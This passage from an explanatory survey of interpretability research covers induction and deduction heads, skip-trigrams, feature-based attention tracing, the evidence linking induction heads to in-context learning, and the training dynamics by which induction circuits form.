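The same study did not find a similarly simple channel between previous-token heads and induction heads. One likely reason is that position information needs only a few numbers, while an induction head has to recognise any of about 50,000 tokens. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) also traces the signals between heads in the indirect-object circuit, and describes redundant paths that earlier work had not shown in detail.

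### Deduction heads in a path-finding model

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with six layers and one head per layer to find paths in trees. Each prompt lists the connections in a tree of 16 nodes, followed by a goal and the root, and the model has to output the path from the root to the goal. It output the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

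For example, suppose node 1 leads to nodes 2 and 3, node 3 leads to nodes 4 and 5, and the goal is 5. The prompt contains the pairs "1 2", "1 3", "3 4" and "3 5". The model works backwards from the goal:

1. In each pair, the first layer's head copies the starting node into the position of the node it leads to. The position of 5 now also contains 3, and the position of 3 in "1 3" also contains 1. The same head copies the goal, 5, to the end of the prompt.
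2. The second layer's head looks for the pair that leads to 5 and copies its starting node, 3, to the end.
3. The third layer's head looks for the pair that leads to 3 and copies 1. This is the root, so the first step of the path is from 1 to 3.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in the later layers "deduction heads". They resemble induction heads but work in the opposite direction:

| | Induction head | Deduction head |
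|---|---|---|
| Pattern | A B … A, predict B | A B … B, copy A |
| Where it attends | B | B |
| What it matches there | The copied identity of A | B's own identity |
| What it copies | B's own identity | The copied identity of A |

The first layer's head is a variation on a previous-token head, so the model again stores a token's identity next to its successor. The new parts are that the key and value swap roles and that the step repeats from layer to layer. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the deduction heads to K-composition. By the definitions given earlier, V-composition seems a better description, because the earlier head supplies the information that the deduction head copies. The query also depends on the first layer, which brings the goal to the end of the prompt.

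The evidence for the first step comes from linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the residual stream. A probe at the second node's position could identify both nodes of a pair with an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases detected, and 1.00 is a perfect score.

The researchers tested the backward steps with causal scrubbing, replacing a head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. But they measured this against a baseline model that gives every token the same probability. With 35 tokens, the baseline's loss is about 3.6, so if the normal loss is near zero, a scrubbed loss of 0.18 would still count as 95% recovered. Redwood used a much stricter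 baseline to get its 35% for the naive account of induction.

On longer paths, the heads in the last two layers no longer fit the label. After the same swaps, the model confidently gave wrong answers. These heads also help with a simpler strategy for choosing the next node:

- They attend to the second node of every pair, except pairs that start at the current node.
- Each attended pair lowers the logit of its second node and raises that of its first node.
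- Leaves elsewhere in the tree lose because they never start a pair. Other nodes elsewhere gain and lose about equally.
- A child of the current node escapes the loss, and gains if it has children of its own.

The model therefore favours child nodes that are not dead ends. It also works backwards from other nodes in parallel and stores these partial paths at positions whose tokens it no longer needs. Replacing the stored information had no effect on paths of up to four steps, a minimal effect on five-step paths, and a significant effect on longer ones.

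Even in the tiny model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, the description "deduction heads in layers two to six" is accurate only for some inputs. They mainly analysed lists of connections in one particular order, and they don't know whether large language models solve such tasks in a similar way.

### Skip-trigrams through a bilinear layer

The skip-trigrams for speech in *Weight-based Decomposition*, such as "whisper", a comma and then a quotation mark, come from a model with an MLP. This changes how a skip-trigram works. Suppose a head gives an earlier token A attention α. The MLP's input is then

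x = b + α a′

where b is the embedding of the current token B, and a′ is the embedding of A after it has passed through the head's OV matrix. (This leaves out the other tokens in the text.) Each neuron in a bilinear MLP multiplies two readings of x:

(w · x)(v · x) = (w · b)(v · b) + α [(w · b)(v · a′) + (w · a′)(v · b)] + α² (w · a′)(v · a′)

The first term on the right depends only on B, so it adds to the model's bigrams. The bracketed term depends on both A and B, and its effect on a third token C gives a skip-trigram. The last term depends on A and its attention weight.

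This gets around the "keep … in bay" problem, which a single attention head can't do. One neuron can respond to the combination of "keep" and "in" and make "mind" more likely, while another responds to "keep" and "at" and makes "bay" more likely. As a made-up example, suppose w · b is 1 for the current token a neuron responds to and 0 for the other, v · a′ is 6 for "keep", and α is 0.5. After "keep … in", the first neuron's value is 0.5 × 1 × 6 = 3 and the second's is 0.5 × 0 × 6 = 0.

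The researchers knew what to look for from the definition of a skip-trigram, and they could read the bracketed term exactly from the weights because the model has no layer normalisation. They found that another head mainly helps to close quotations. Its largest weight is 18.67, for an earlier quotation mark followed by a comma. The largest weight in the head that opens speech is 3.79.

However, these weights leave out α, so they show what would happen if the head attended from the comma to "whisper", but not whether it does. The same model also seems to override some of its skip-trigrams. One part of the MLP lowers the logit of "swim" when related words have already appeared. The researchers suspect that this part cancels the attention heads' predictions in favour of more specific ones from the MLP.

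### Tracing induction through learned features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention in a deep model through features learned by sparse autoencoders instead of tokens. If the query's position contains features u_m with strengths a_m, and the key's position contains features u_n with strengths b_n, the attention score is approximately

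score = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (u_mᵀ W_QK u_n)

The full version adds terms for biases and for whatever the features don't capture. This is the same step as expanding attention scores in a two-layer model, except that each part is a feature instead of a path from an earlier head.

Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and ends with another "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". An earlier method held the attention patterns fixed, so it could only show that the model copied "Sally". The new method also shows part of why the relevant heads attend to "Sally": they attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

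The preceding step also differs from the textbook circuit, in which a previous-token head attends to a token based on its position. The heads that carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally" rely mainly on a match between features for first names and features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues didn't study the effect of position, though, so these heads may use it too.

A similar text about Aunt Mary Sue ends with "Aunt Mary", and the model predicts "Sue". Here the method finds the familiar match between "Mary" and "token after Mary", and a separate match between features for aunts' and uncles' names. The table gives made-up contributions to the score:

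| Query feature | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 5 | 0 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0 | 3 |

The two zeros mean that these are independent reasons to attend to "Sue". A head that compared only one property would have a table whose rows are multiples of each other. The real heads use several more such pairs, so the usual description of induction is correct here but incomplete.

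Luger and colleagues found looser induction heads that match words across languages, opposites, and the first items of two different lists. They also found two heads connected by K-composition, as in an induction circuit, but the later one seems to detect a mismatch instead of a match. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the earlier head copies Zambian features to an unrelated "a", and the later head attends to this "a" from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

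The feature method explains attention scores better than it explains attention patterns, because it doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to the other tokens. Its interventions also had to change many heads, roughly 3–10% of all heads in the aunt example. Kamath and colleagues suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

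### Heads that only look like induction heads

A head can look like an induction head on a few prompts for the wrong reason. In half of the indirect-object sentences, the subject comes first and is followed by "and". A head that always attended to "and" would look like an induction head on all of those sentences. More sentences from the same templates wouldn't reveal the mistake, but testing the head on random tokens would.

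Wang and colleagues ran that test, so the label "induction head" is well supported for heads 5.5 and 6.9. The support is weaker for 5.8 and 5.9, which they call "fuzzy" induction heads. Head 5.8 gives less than 10% of its attention to the word after the subject's first mention, and head 5.9 also attends to tokens before the subject.

Even a well-supported label may not explain what a head contributes to a task. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 copy tokens on random sequences, but the indirect-object circuit uses them to locate a name. Wang and colleagues note this difference and list a fuller analysis of these heads as unfinished work. When researchers use an induction head in a new explanation, the account of its matching step often carries over, but they still have to find out what later layers do with the result.

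A head's label can also be too narrow. Kamath and colleagues explained Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to multiple-choice questions in terms of heads that attend to features for "correct answer". They warned that they had named the heads after their role on the prompt being studied, and that they expected the heads to have other roles too. Luger and colleagues later examined one of these heads on a wide range of text, and none of the strongest-attention examples they saw was a multiple-choice question. The head also helped label the sentiment of texts and continue dialogues. In each case it copied content that the model had marked as relevant, much as an induction head copies a token.

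Labels for heads also get repeated without the evidence behind them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The description gives 5.8 and 6.9 as the standard induction heads, but 5.8 is a fuzzy one that replaces one of the two well-tested heads. It also states that the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit, but they mainly redirect the name movers' attention.

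The best protection against a mistaken explanation is a description precise enough that a test could show it is wrong. Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head probably has a single function, but they aren't convinced, because they can't yet describe that function clearly enough to check it against every example.

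## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning

"In-context learning" has two meanings. In the narrower one, a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", for instance, it answers "slow". Researchers also call this few-shot learning, and they measure it by accuracy on the task. In the broader meaning, in-context learning is any improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. Olsson and colleagues took the broader meaning from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. Their measure is

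L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

which is the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. Later papers call it the token-loss difference. If the two losses are 2.8 and 2.4, the difference is 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The typical probability of the right token is then e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

The two measures can give different results. A name that recurs throughout a story makes later tokens easier to predict, but involves no task. A prompt with five short word pairs demonstrates a task, but may end before the 50th token. Evidence about one kind of in-context learning therefore may not apply to the other.

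### The 2022 hypothesis and the change during training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads provide most in-context learning, in the broader sense, in transformers of every size. They suggested that, besides literal copying, the same kind of circuit could complete "A* B* … A" with B, where A* and B* only resemble A and B. To support their proposal, they studied 34 models at many points during training and removed single heads more than 50,000 times.

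The first piece of evidence is that three changes coincided early in training. The token-loss difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared, and the training loss briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in its curve. Only the one-layer models showed none of these changes.

The paper's main text places this "phase change" between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for large models. Its technical details give 1 to 3 billion for the small models. The discrepancy matters a little because the learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens. But the one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

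Predictions for individual tokens also changed as expected if induction heads were responsible. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the phrase had appeared earlier. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues list several reasons for caution:

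- They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, so two changes could seem simultaneous without being so.
- The models may have learned at this point to combine layers in general. Induction heads would then be one result among several, and the others could also improve in-context learning.
- A constant difference doesn't imply a constant mechanism. The loss on the 50th token keeps falling during training, so a gap of 0.4 nats may require new mechanisms later on.

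More than 75% of the final token-loss difference develops during the phase change. Because of the second problem, this figure isn't an estimate of how much induction heads contribute.

### Smeared keys

A stronger test is to change when induction heads can form and see whether in-context learning moves with them. An ordinary one-layer model has difficulty with induction because the key at B contains no information about the A before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by mixing each key with the one before:

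k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, α is a number each head learns, and σ turns α into a weight between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key. If σ(α) is 0.1, the new key at B comes 90% from A and 10% from B. A later A can then match this key directly, without a previous-token head. The values don't change, so the head still copies B.

With these "smeared keys", one-layer models went through the phase change and developed the in-context learning they had lacked. Two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the coincidence in time, because the researchers caused the shift themselves.

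Smeared keys still don't isolate induction completely, because they help with anything that depends on the token before the attended one, and induction is only the most obvious example. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, but accept that larger models may have other mechanisms.

### Removing heads from small models

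Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from their small models, which had up to six layers. They used zero ablation and froze the attention patterns. From the start of the phase change to the end of training, almost all of the token-loss difference in the attention-only models seemed to come from induction heads.

The result is fairly easy to interpret in these models because all information from earlier text comes through the heads, and the heads' contributions to the logits add together, apart from the final normalisation.

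For most other heads, removing the head increased the token-loss difference. Suppose the losses at positions 50 and 500 are 2.8 and 2.4, and removing a head that helps with grammar raises them to 3.2 and 2.5. The model is now worse at both positions, but the difference has grown from 0.4 to 0.7. A head's effect on the token-loss difference therefore isn't the same as its effect on the quality of predictions. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the difference grows because some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of language and from the context, so a model that loses some of that knowledge relies more on the context.

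The effects of removing heads are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. An MLP might need information from either of two heads, so removing one would have little effect even if the pair were essential. Removing a head could also disrupt an MLP adapted to that head's typical output. Olsson and colleagues therefore call the removals only suggestive evidence of how much in-context learning comes from induction heads in small models with MLPs. They did not run the experiment on their large models, where it would have taken much more compute.

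### Extending the claim to large models

The case for large models rests partly on examples, such as the pattern-matching head mentioned earlier, which recognises categories. Olsson and colleagues gave their 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. With four equally common categories, a head that attended to earlier lines regardless of category would put about 25% there.

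This head also passes the random-token test, so the example shows that one head can both copy literally and match categories. It doesn't show how often such heads are responsible for in-context learning in large models.

The way induction heads work is another reason to expect them to contribute something to in-context learning. A head that finds similar earlier cases and copies what followed should become more useful as the text provides more cases. In two-layer attention-only models, the only other plausible candidates for explaining in-context learning are plain copying heads, but one-layer models also have these and learn little from context.

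Finally, small and large models behave alike on every measurement in the paper. Both go through the phase change and end with a token-loss difference of about 0.4 nats. Olsson and colleagues argue that the simplest explanation is a shared mechanism. They also warn that large models have room for other kinds of composition, which together could contribute more than induction does.

The table gives their grades for the evidence that induction heads provide the majority of in-context learning.

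| Evidence | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the phase change | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Examples of looser matching | None | None | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
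| Similarity between small and large models | None | None | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence as strong and causal in all the small models and medium in the large ones.

Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The token-loss difference starts at token 50, so it leaves out this early gain. If a two-layer model can match one with 13 billion parameters on this measure, the measure is probably a poor guide to how well models learn tasks from examples.

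### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested few-shot learning directly. When they removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, performance fell significantly on both language tasks and abstract pattern-recognition tasks. If these heads matter because they do induction, the result extends the 2022 claim to the narrower meaning of in-context learning.

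*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* casts doubt on that condition. The study compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which represent the task in a prompt, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, the researchers:

1. average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms;
2. shuffle the answers in other prompts for that task, so that the examples no longer show what to do;
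3. insert the average output into the model as it reads a shuffled prompt, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

The researchers took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was only 5–15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and the reverse was also true. An experiment that removes many induction heads will therefore also remove heads that help to represent tasks.

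The researchers first removed heads without correcting for this. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. Removing function-vector heads reduced it even more, especially in larger models. The researchers then removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. When they removed function-vector heads but spared the top induction heads, accuracy still fell substantially.

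The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads because their score measures how much they help with few-shot tasks, while an induction score only measures attention on random tokens. The 2025 study reduces this bias by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the effect of removing them on 19 others. The result therefore isn't circular, and it shows that the same heads help with many tasks, but it doesn't explain how they identify the task.

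If a head both does induction and represents tasks, the exclusion spares it, so its contribution isn't counted toward induction. The result is therefore good evidence that few-shot learning in larger models doesn't depend much on heads that do only induction, but weaker evidence that induction plays no part.

The ranking was reversed for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed with size. This supports the 2022 claim in its original, broader sense and provides some of the causal evidence that Olsson and colleagues lacked for larger models. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had no clearly larger effect than removing random heads. This fits poorly with the 2022 results for small models with MLPs, although the two studies chose and removed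 heads differently.

### Copying whole words

Another part of the 2022 hypothesis is that the same heads do both literal copying and looser matching. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* tests this in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. It distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

The word "waxwing" is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose a text contains some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeats the random tokens. A token induction head at the last repeated token should make "w" more likely. A head that copies the whole word should also help the model predict "ax", the token after "w". To look for such heads, the researchers replaced the first half of the text with other tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They then restored one head's output at the last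 repeated token and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose.

The heads that did best on this test (concept heads) were mostly different from those that copied random tokens (token heads), and they attended to different places. Llama-2-7B splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". Just before the word was repeated, token heads attended to "window" in the earlier copy, while concept heads attended to "ane". The model has usually put a word's meaning together by its last token.

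The researchers then gave the models a list of ten words and had them produce a matching list, such as translations or synonyms. They replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages. In Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
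| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

The models can still copy English words after either removal because they can copy them by token or by meaning. When the researchers removed 32 token heads and asked for exact copies of longer texts, the models started to paraphrase. Llama-3-8B, for example, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent list comprehension.

These results support the idea that induction extends beyond literal copying, but they count against using a test on random tokens to find the heads responsible. The two kinds of head weren't completely separate, since some heads attended to both the next token and the end of the word. The difference between the two kinds was also weaker for single-token words, and removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B.

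Concept heads overlap somewhat with function-vector heads. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score also had the highest function-vector score. But in translation, concept heads mainly carry the meaning of the word, while function-vector heads mainly carry the language to translate it into. Moving the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt about another word made Llama-2-7B produce the Chinese word for "child". Moving the outputs of function-vector heads between prompts changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

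### Evidence from a speech model

Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, provide more recent evidence in favour of induction heads. They studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on a mixture of text and speech. Each prompt contained a written sentence, a recording of it, and a second sentence for the model to speak. In the basic version of the task, the two sentences had no words in common. One example still clearly improved the model's performance, and a second improved it further.

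Pouw and colleagues calculated each head's prefix-matching score on the prompts themselves, separately for speech and text. The top 50 heads for speech and the top 50 for text shared 25 heads. Setting the output of either group to zero caused a large drop in performance, while removing 50 random heads had little effect. Removing only the 25 heads specific to speech was almost as harmful as removing the full speech group, but removing the 25 specific to text did less harm.

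Pouw and colleagues conclude that induction heads causally contribute to learning from spoken examples. But they didn't exclude function-vector heads from the ablation, so their result has the same ambiguity as Crosbie and Shutova's. Zero ablation can also disrupt later layers for unrelated reasons, although ablating random heads partly controls for this.

Each speech token covers only 25 milliseconds, so tokens recur often, and heads that match them may help the model produce intelligible speech in general. Removing these heads could then ruin the output even if the model had learned the task from the example. A clearer test would check whether the model without these heads could still continue a recording that contains no task to learn.

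### Training without a reward for copying

Removing heads from a fully trained model can't show whether induction was necessary earlier in training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, few-shot accuracy begins to rise about when induction heads appear, around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector scores don't start to rise until about step 16,000. Since many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, the researchers speculate that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

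Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the importance of copying by changing what the model is trained to predict. Their method, Hapax, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. If a pair of adjacent tokens has already occurred in the text, the second token of the repeated pair stays in the input but doesn't count towards the training loss. In "the cat slept and the cat", for example, the model isn't trained to predict the second "cat".

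They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with this rule, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. It also had fewer and weaker induction heads. To check that this wasn't just the result of learning from fewer tokens, they trained another model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, that model continued 93.5% of the random sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

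The main question was whether the Hapax model could still learn what Şahin and colleagues call abstractive tasks, whose answers can't simply be copied from the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for example, the model has to supply "Cairo" itself. Some of the 34 tasks have only a few possible answers, and the right one often appears in the examples by chance, so the researchers also tested prompts in which none of the examples contained the right answer.

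| Tasks and prompts | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, right answer not in examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard prompts | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, right answer not in examples | 4.7% | 18.1% |

With standard prompts, the two models were about equally accurate overall. When the examples did not include the right answer, the Hapax model did better, and both models began to learn the tasks at similar points in training. Function-vector and concept heads still developed. This is strong evidence that few-shot learning does not need the abrupt formation of strong induction heads.

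The Hapax model's lead on the second kind of prompt is harder to interpret. At every token that counts in its training, the correct next token has never followed the current token earlier in the text. Copying what came next last time is therefore always wrong at these tokens, so training discourages it. Avoiding such copying helps when the examples contain only wrong answers. The model may be better at avoiding those answers without being better at recognising the task, which would also explain its poor results on the standard sentence-level prompts.

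Some ability to copy remained, so the experiment doesn't show that few-shot learning could develop without any induction. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison uses one training run per method. A comparison of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

Şahin and colleagues also measured the token-loss difference. It rose suddenly in the ordinary model, as Olsson and colleagues had found in 2022, but seemed to get worse during training in the Hapax model, even as that model learned abstractive tasks. They then calculated it only for texts in which induction couldn't predict either the 50th or the 500th token. The sudden rise in the ordinary model disappeared, and the two models did not differ significantly. The rise found in 2022 therefore seems to come mainly from text that a model can predict by copying.

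## How induction circuits form during training

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would lower the loss. This makes it puzzling that induction circuits form. A previous-token head does little to lower the loss until a later head uses its output, and the later head can't attend to the right token until the previous-token head works. Yet Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appeared abruptly in every model they tested with at least two layers.

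### Why the parts improve together

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate the problem with a toy model that has to learn three vectors, although only their product affects the loss. In a simpler version with three numbers, a, b and c should each reach 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The size of the gradient for a is

(1 − abc) · bc

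If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If b and c were already 1, it would be 0.9, or 90 times as large. All three numbers therefore grow slowly at first, but as any one of them grows, the other two grow faster. The table shows how long the product takes to rise, in arbitrary units of training time, when the remaining numbers start at 0.1.

| Already correct | Time until abc reaches 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
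|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| c | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| b and c | 0 | 2.2 |

Everything in the model changes continuously. After five units of time, the three numbers have each doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, but their product is still only 0.008, and the loss has barely moved. The rise takes about as long with the interaction as without it, so the interaction mainly adds a long delay before the rise.

### Finding the interacting parts by clamping

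Singh and colleagues looked for similar interactions in a two-layer attention-only transformer. Each training sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters. The model has to give that character's label. The labels are random in every sequence, so the model can't memorise them.

The model first learned to split its prediction equally between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, the loss fell suddenly as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The model also did well on characters that were not in its training data.

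Singh and colleagues divide the induction circuit into five steps: (1) attending to the previous token, (2) copying it forward, (3) reading the induction head's query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream, (4) matching the query to the key, and (5) copying the value to the output.

To see how learning one of these steps affects learning the others, they clamped some steps by replacing the relevant activations with those of a perfect version from the start of training. The model then had to learn only the remaining steps. They kept only one second-layer head, the one that became strongest in the full model.

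| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Step 1 | Steps 2 to 5 | A similar curve |
| Steps 1 and 2 | Matching and copying | A much sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Steps 1 and 2, and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Steps 1 and 2, and copying | Matching | A nearly smooth decline |
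| Steps 1 and 2, and matching | Copying | A smooth decline |

Matching here means step 4 plus the reading of queries and keys, and copying means step 5 plus the reading of values. Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to cause the sudden drop: the first-layer head, matching and copying. Copying's role was the least expected, because earlier researchers had mostly treated it as easy and concentrated on matching.

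Deciding whether a curve is smooth involves some judgment, but a second experiment supports the division. Training on more characters slowed learning to match but not learning to copy, and training with more possible labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the full circuit, so its timing alone wouldn't have been enough to tell which part was responsible. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might similarly delay induction in language models, though they tested only the character task.

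### Several heads for the same job

All the second-layer heads in the full model did some induction. The strongest, head 3, achieved about 98% accuracy with the other second-layer heads turned off. Turning off only head 3 also left accuracy at about 98%, because the weaker heads together made up for its loss. Turning off any other single head had almost no effect.

The heads' contributions add up, so a test that removes one head at a time can make a useful head look irrelevant. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend also testing what each head can do alone. The first layer was similarly redundant. Three previous-token heads supplied input to the induction heads, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads by itself.

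The spare heads also made training faster. With only one second-layer head, the model still learned the task, whichever head the researchers kept, but it took longer. Head 3 learned fastest on its own, which may explain why it became the strongest. The order in which the other heads emerged is harder to explain. Head 1 emerged second in the full model but was one of the slower heads to learn on its own, so head 3 may have helped it.

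### Weights as associative memories

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) finds that a model can start learning to copy while its attention is still almost uniform. This gives training a place to begin, which it would not obviously have if every part of the induction circuit needed all the others.

Their sequences consist of characters that follow one another with the same frequencies as in Shakespeare's text, except after a few trigger characters. In each sequence, a trigger is always followed by one character chosen at random for that sequence. For example, "a" might always be followed by "k" in one sequence and by "r" in another. The model can store the ordinary bigrams in its weights, but it has to learn the trigger's successor from the context. When the triggers varied between sequences, a two-layer transformer predicted these successors correctly about 95%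 of the time after their first appearance. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, its accuracy was over 99%, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

Bietti and colleagues treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors:

W = Σ α_ij v_j u_iᵀ

Here u_i is an input, v_j is the output associated with it, and α_ij is the strength of the association. If the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying W by u_i gives back only the outputs associated with it. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so this also works approximately for them. The researchers fixed the embeddings and several other matrices at random values so that they could check directly which pairs the remaining matrices had stored.

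An induction circuit needs three such memories:

| Memory | What it associates | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer output | An attended token with the same token as a prediction | First |
| Second-layer attention | The current token with the copy that a previous-token head makes of it | Second |
| First-layer attention | Each position with the one before it | Third |

At the start of training, the second-layer head attends about equally to the whole text, so its output is an average of all the tokens. This average gives poor predictions, but it is still informative because when a trigger recurs, the token that should follow it must already be in the text, while other tokens may be absent. The output matrix can therefore learn to raise the logits of whatever tokens the head attends to. Once it does, attending to the right token lowers the loss, so training can improve the attention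 matrices.

The experiments support the first step most clearly. When Bietti and colleagues froze the output matrix for the first 300 iterations, training the attention matrices achieved nothing during that period. The order of the other two memories is less strict. Learning the second layer's attention with the first layer frozen was easier than the reverse, but training them together worked better still. They also prove that three gradient steps, one for each matrix in this order, can produce the circuit. The proof assumes a simplified model and unlimited data.

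The 50% plateau in the character task looks like the same early stage, since the model could limit its predictions to the labels in the sequence but could not yet pick the right one. In the Shakespeare task, the model learned the ordinary bigrams before the full induction circuit. Edelman and colleagues' models also learned to use counts of single tokens before counts of pairs, although their task had no fixed bigrams to memorise.

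Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, point out a weakness in this account. Bietti and colleagues number positions from the start of the text, so the model has to learn separately that position 7 follows position 6 and that position 200 follows position 199. After the idealised gradient steps, the strength of the association at position t is roughly proportional to

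P(first trigger at t − 1) / t

Both factors tend to be small late in the text, so the previous-token head works poorly there, unlike in real language models. Wang and Sato prove that a model that encodes relative distance avoids the problem. It needs only the association "one position back", which it can learn from examples anywhere in the text. Their experiments on the same kind of bigram task confirm that this model can handle sequences on which the original fails.

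### Competition with memorised answers

A model that has already memorised most of the answers gains less from learning to find them in the context. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this slows the learning of induction in a small attention-only model. The model reads pairs of tokens, then the first token of one pair, and has to predict its partner. Common tokens usually have the same partner in every text, which the model can memorise, but rare tokens have no fixed partner.

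Musat and colleagues prove that 28 numbers can describe the training of a two-layer model with one head per layer, if the weights start in a suitable form. Only four of these grew much in their experiments. Three correspond to attending to the previous token, matching and copying, and together they form an induction circuit. The fourth controls memorised answers. Training only these four numbers gave almost the same results as training the whole model. The proof doesn't show that ordinary starting weights will move towards this form, though they did in the experiments.

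The model memorised common pairs first. After that, training improved the induction circuit only through examples on which the memorised answer was missing or wrong. If a fraction r of the queries are rare tokens, and common tokens have an unusual partner a fraction v of the time, the gradient for induction shrinks to

r + (1 − r)v

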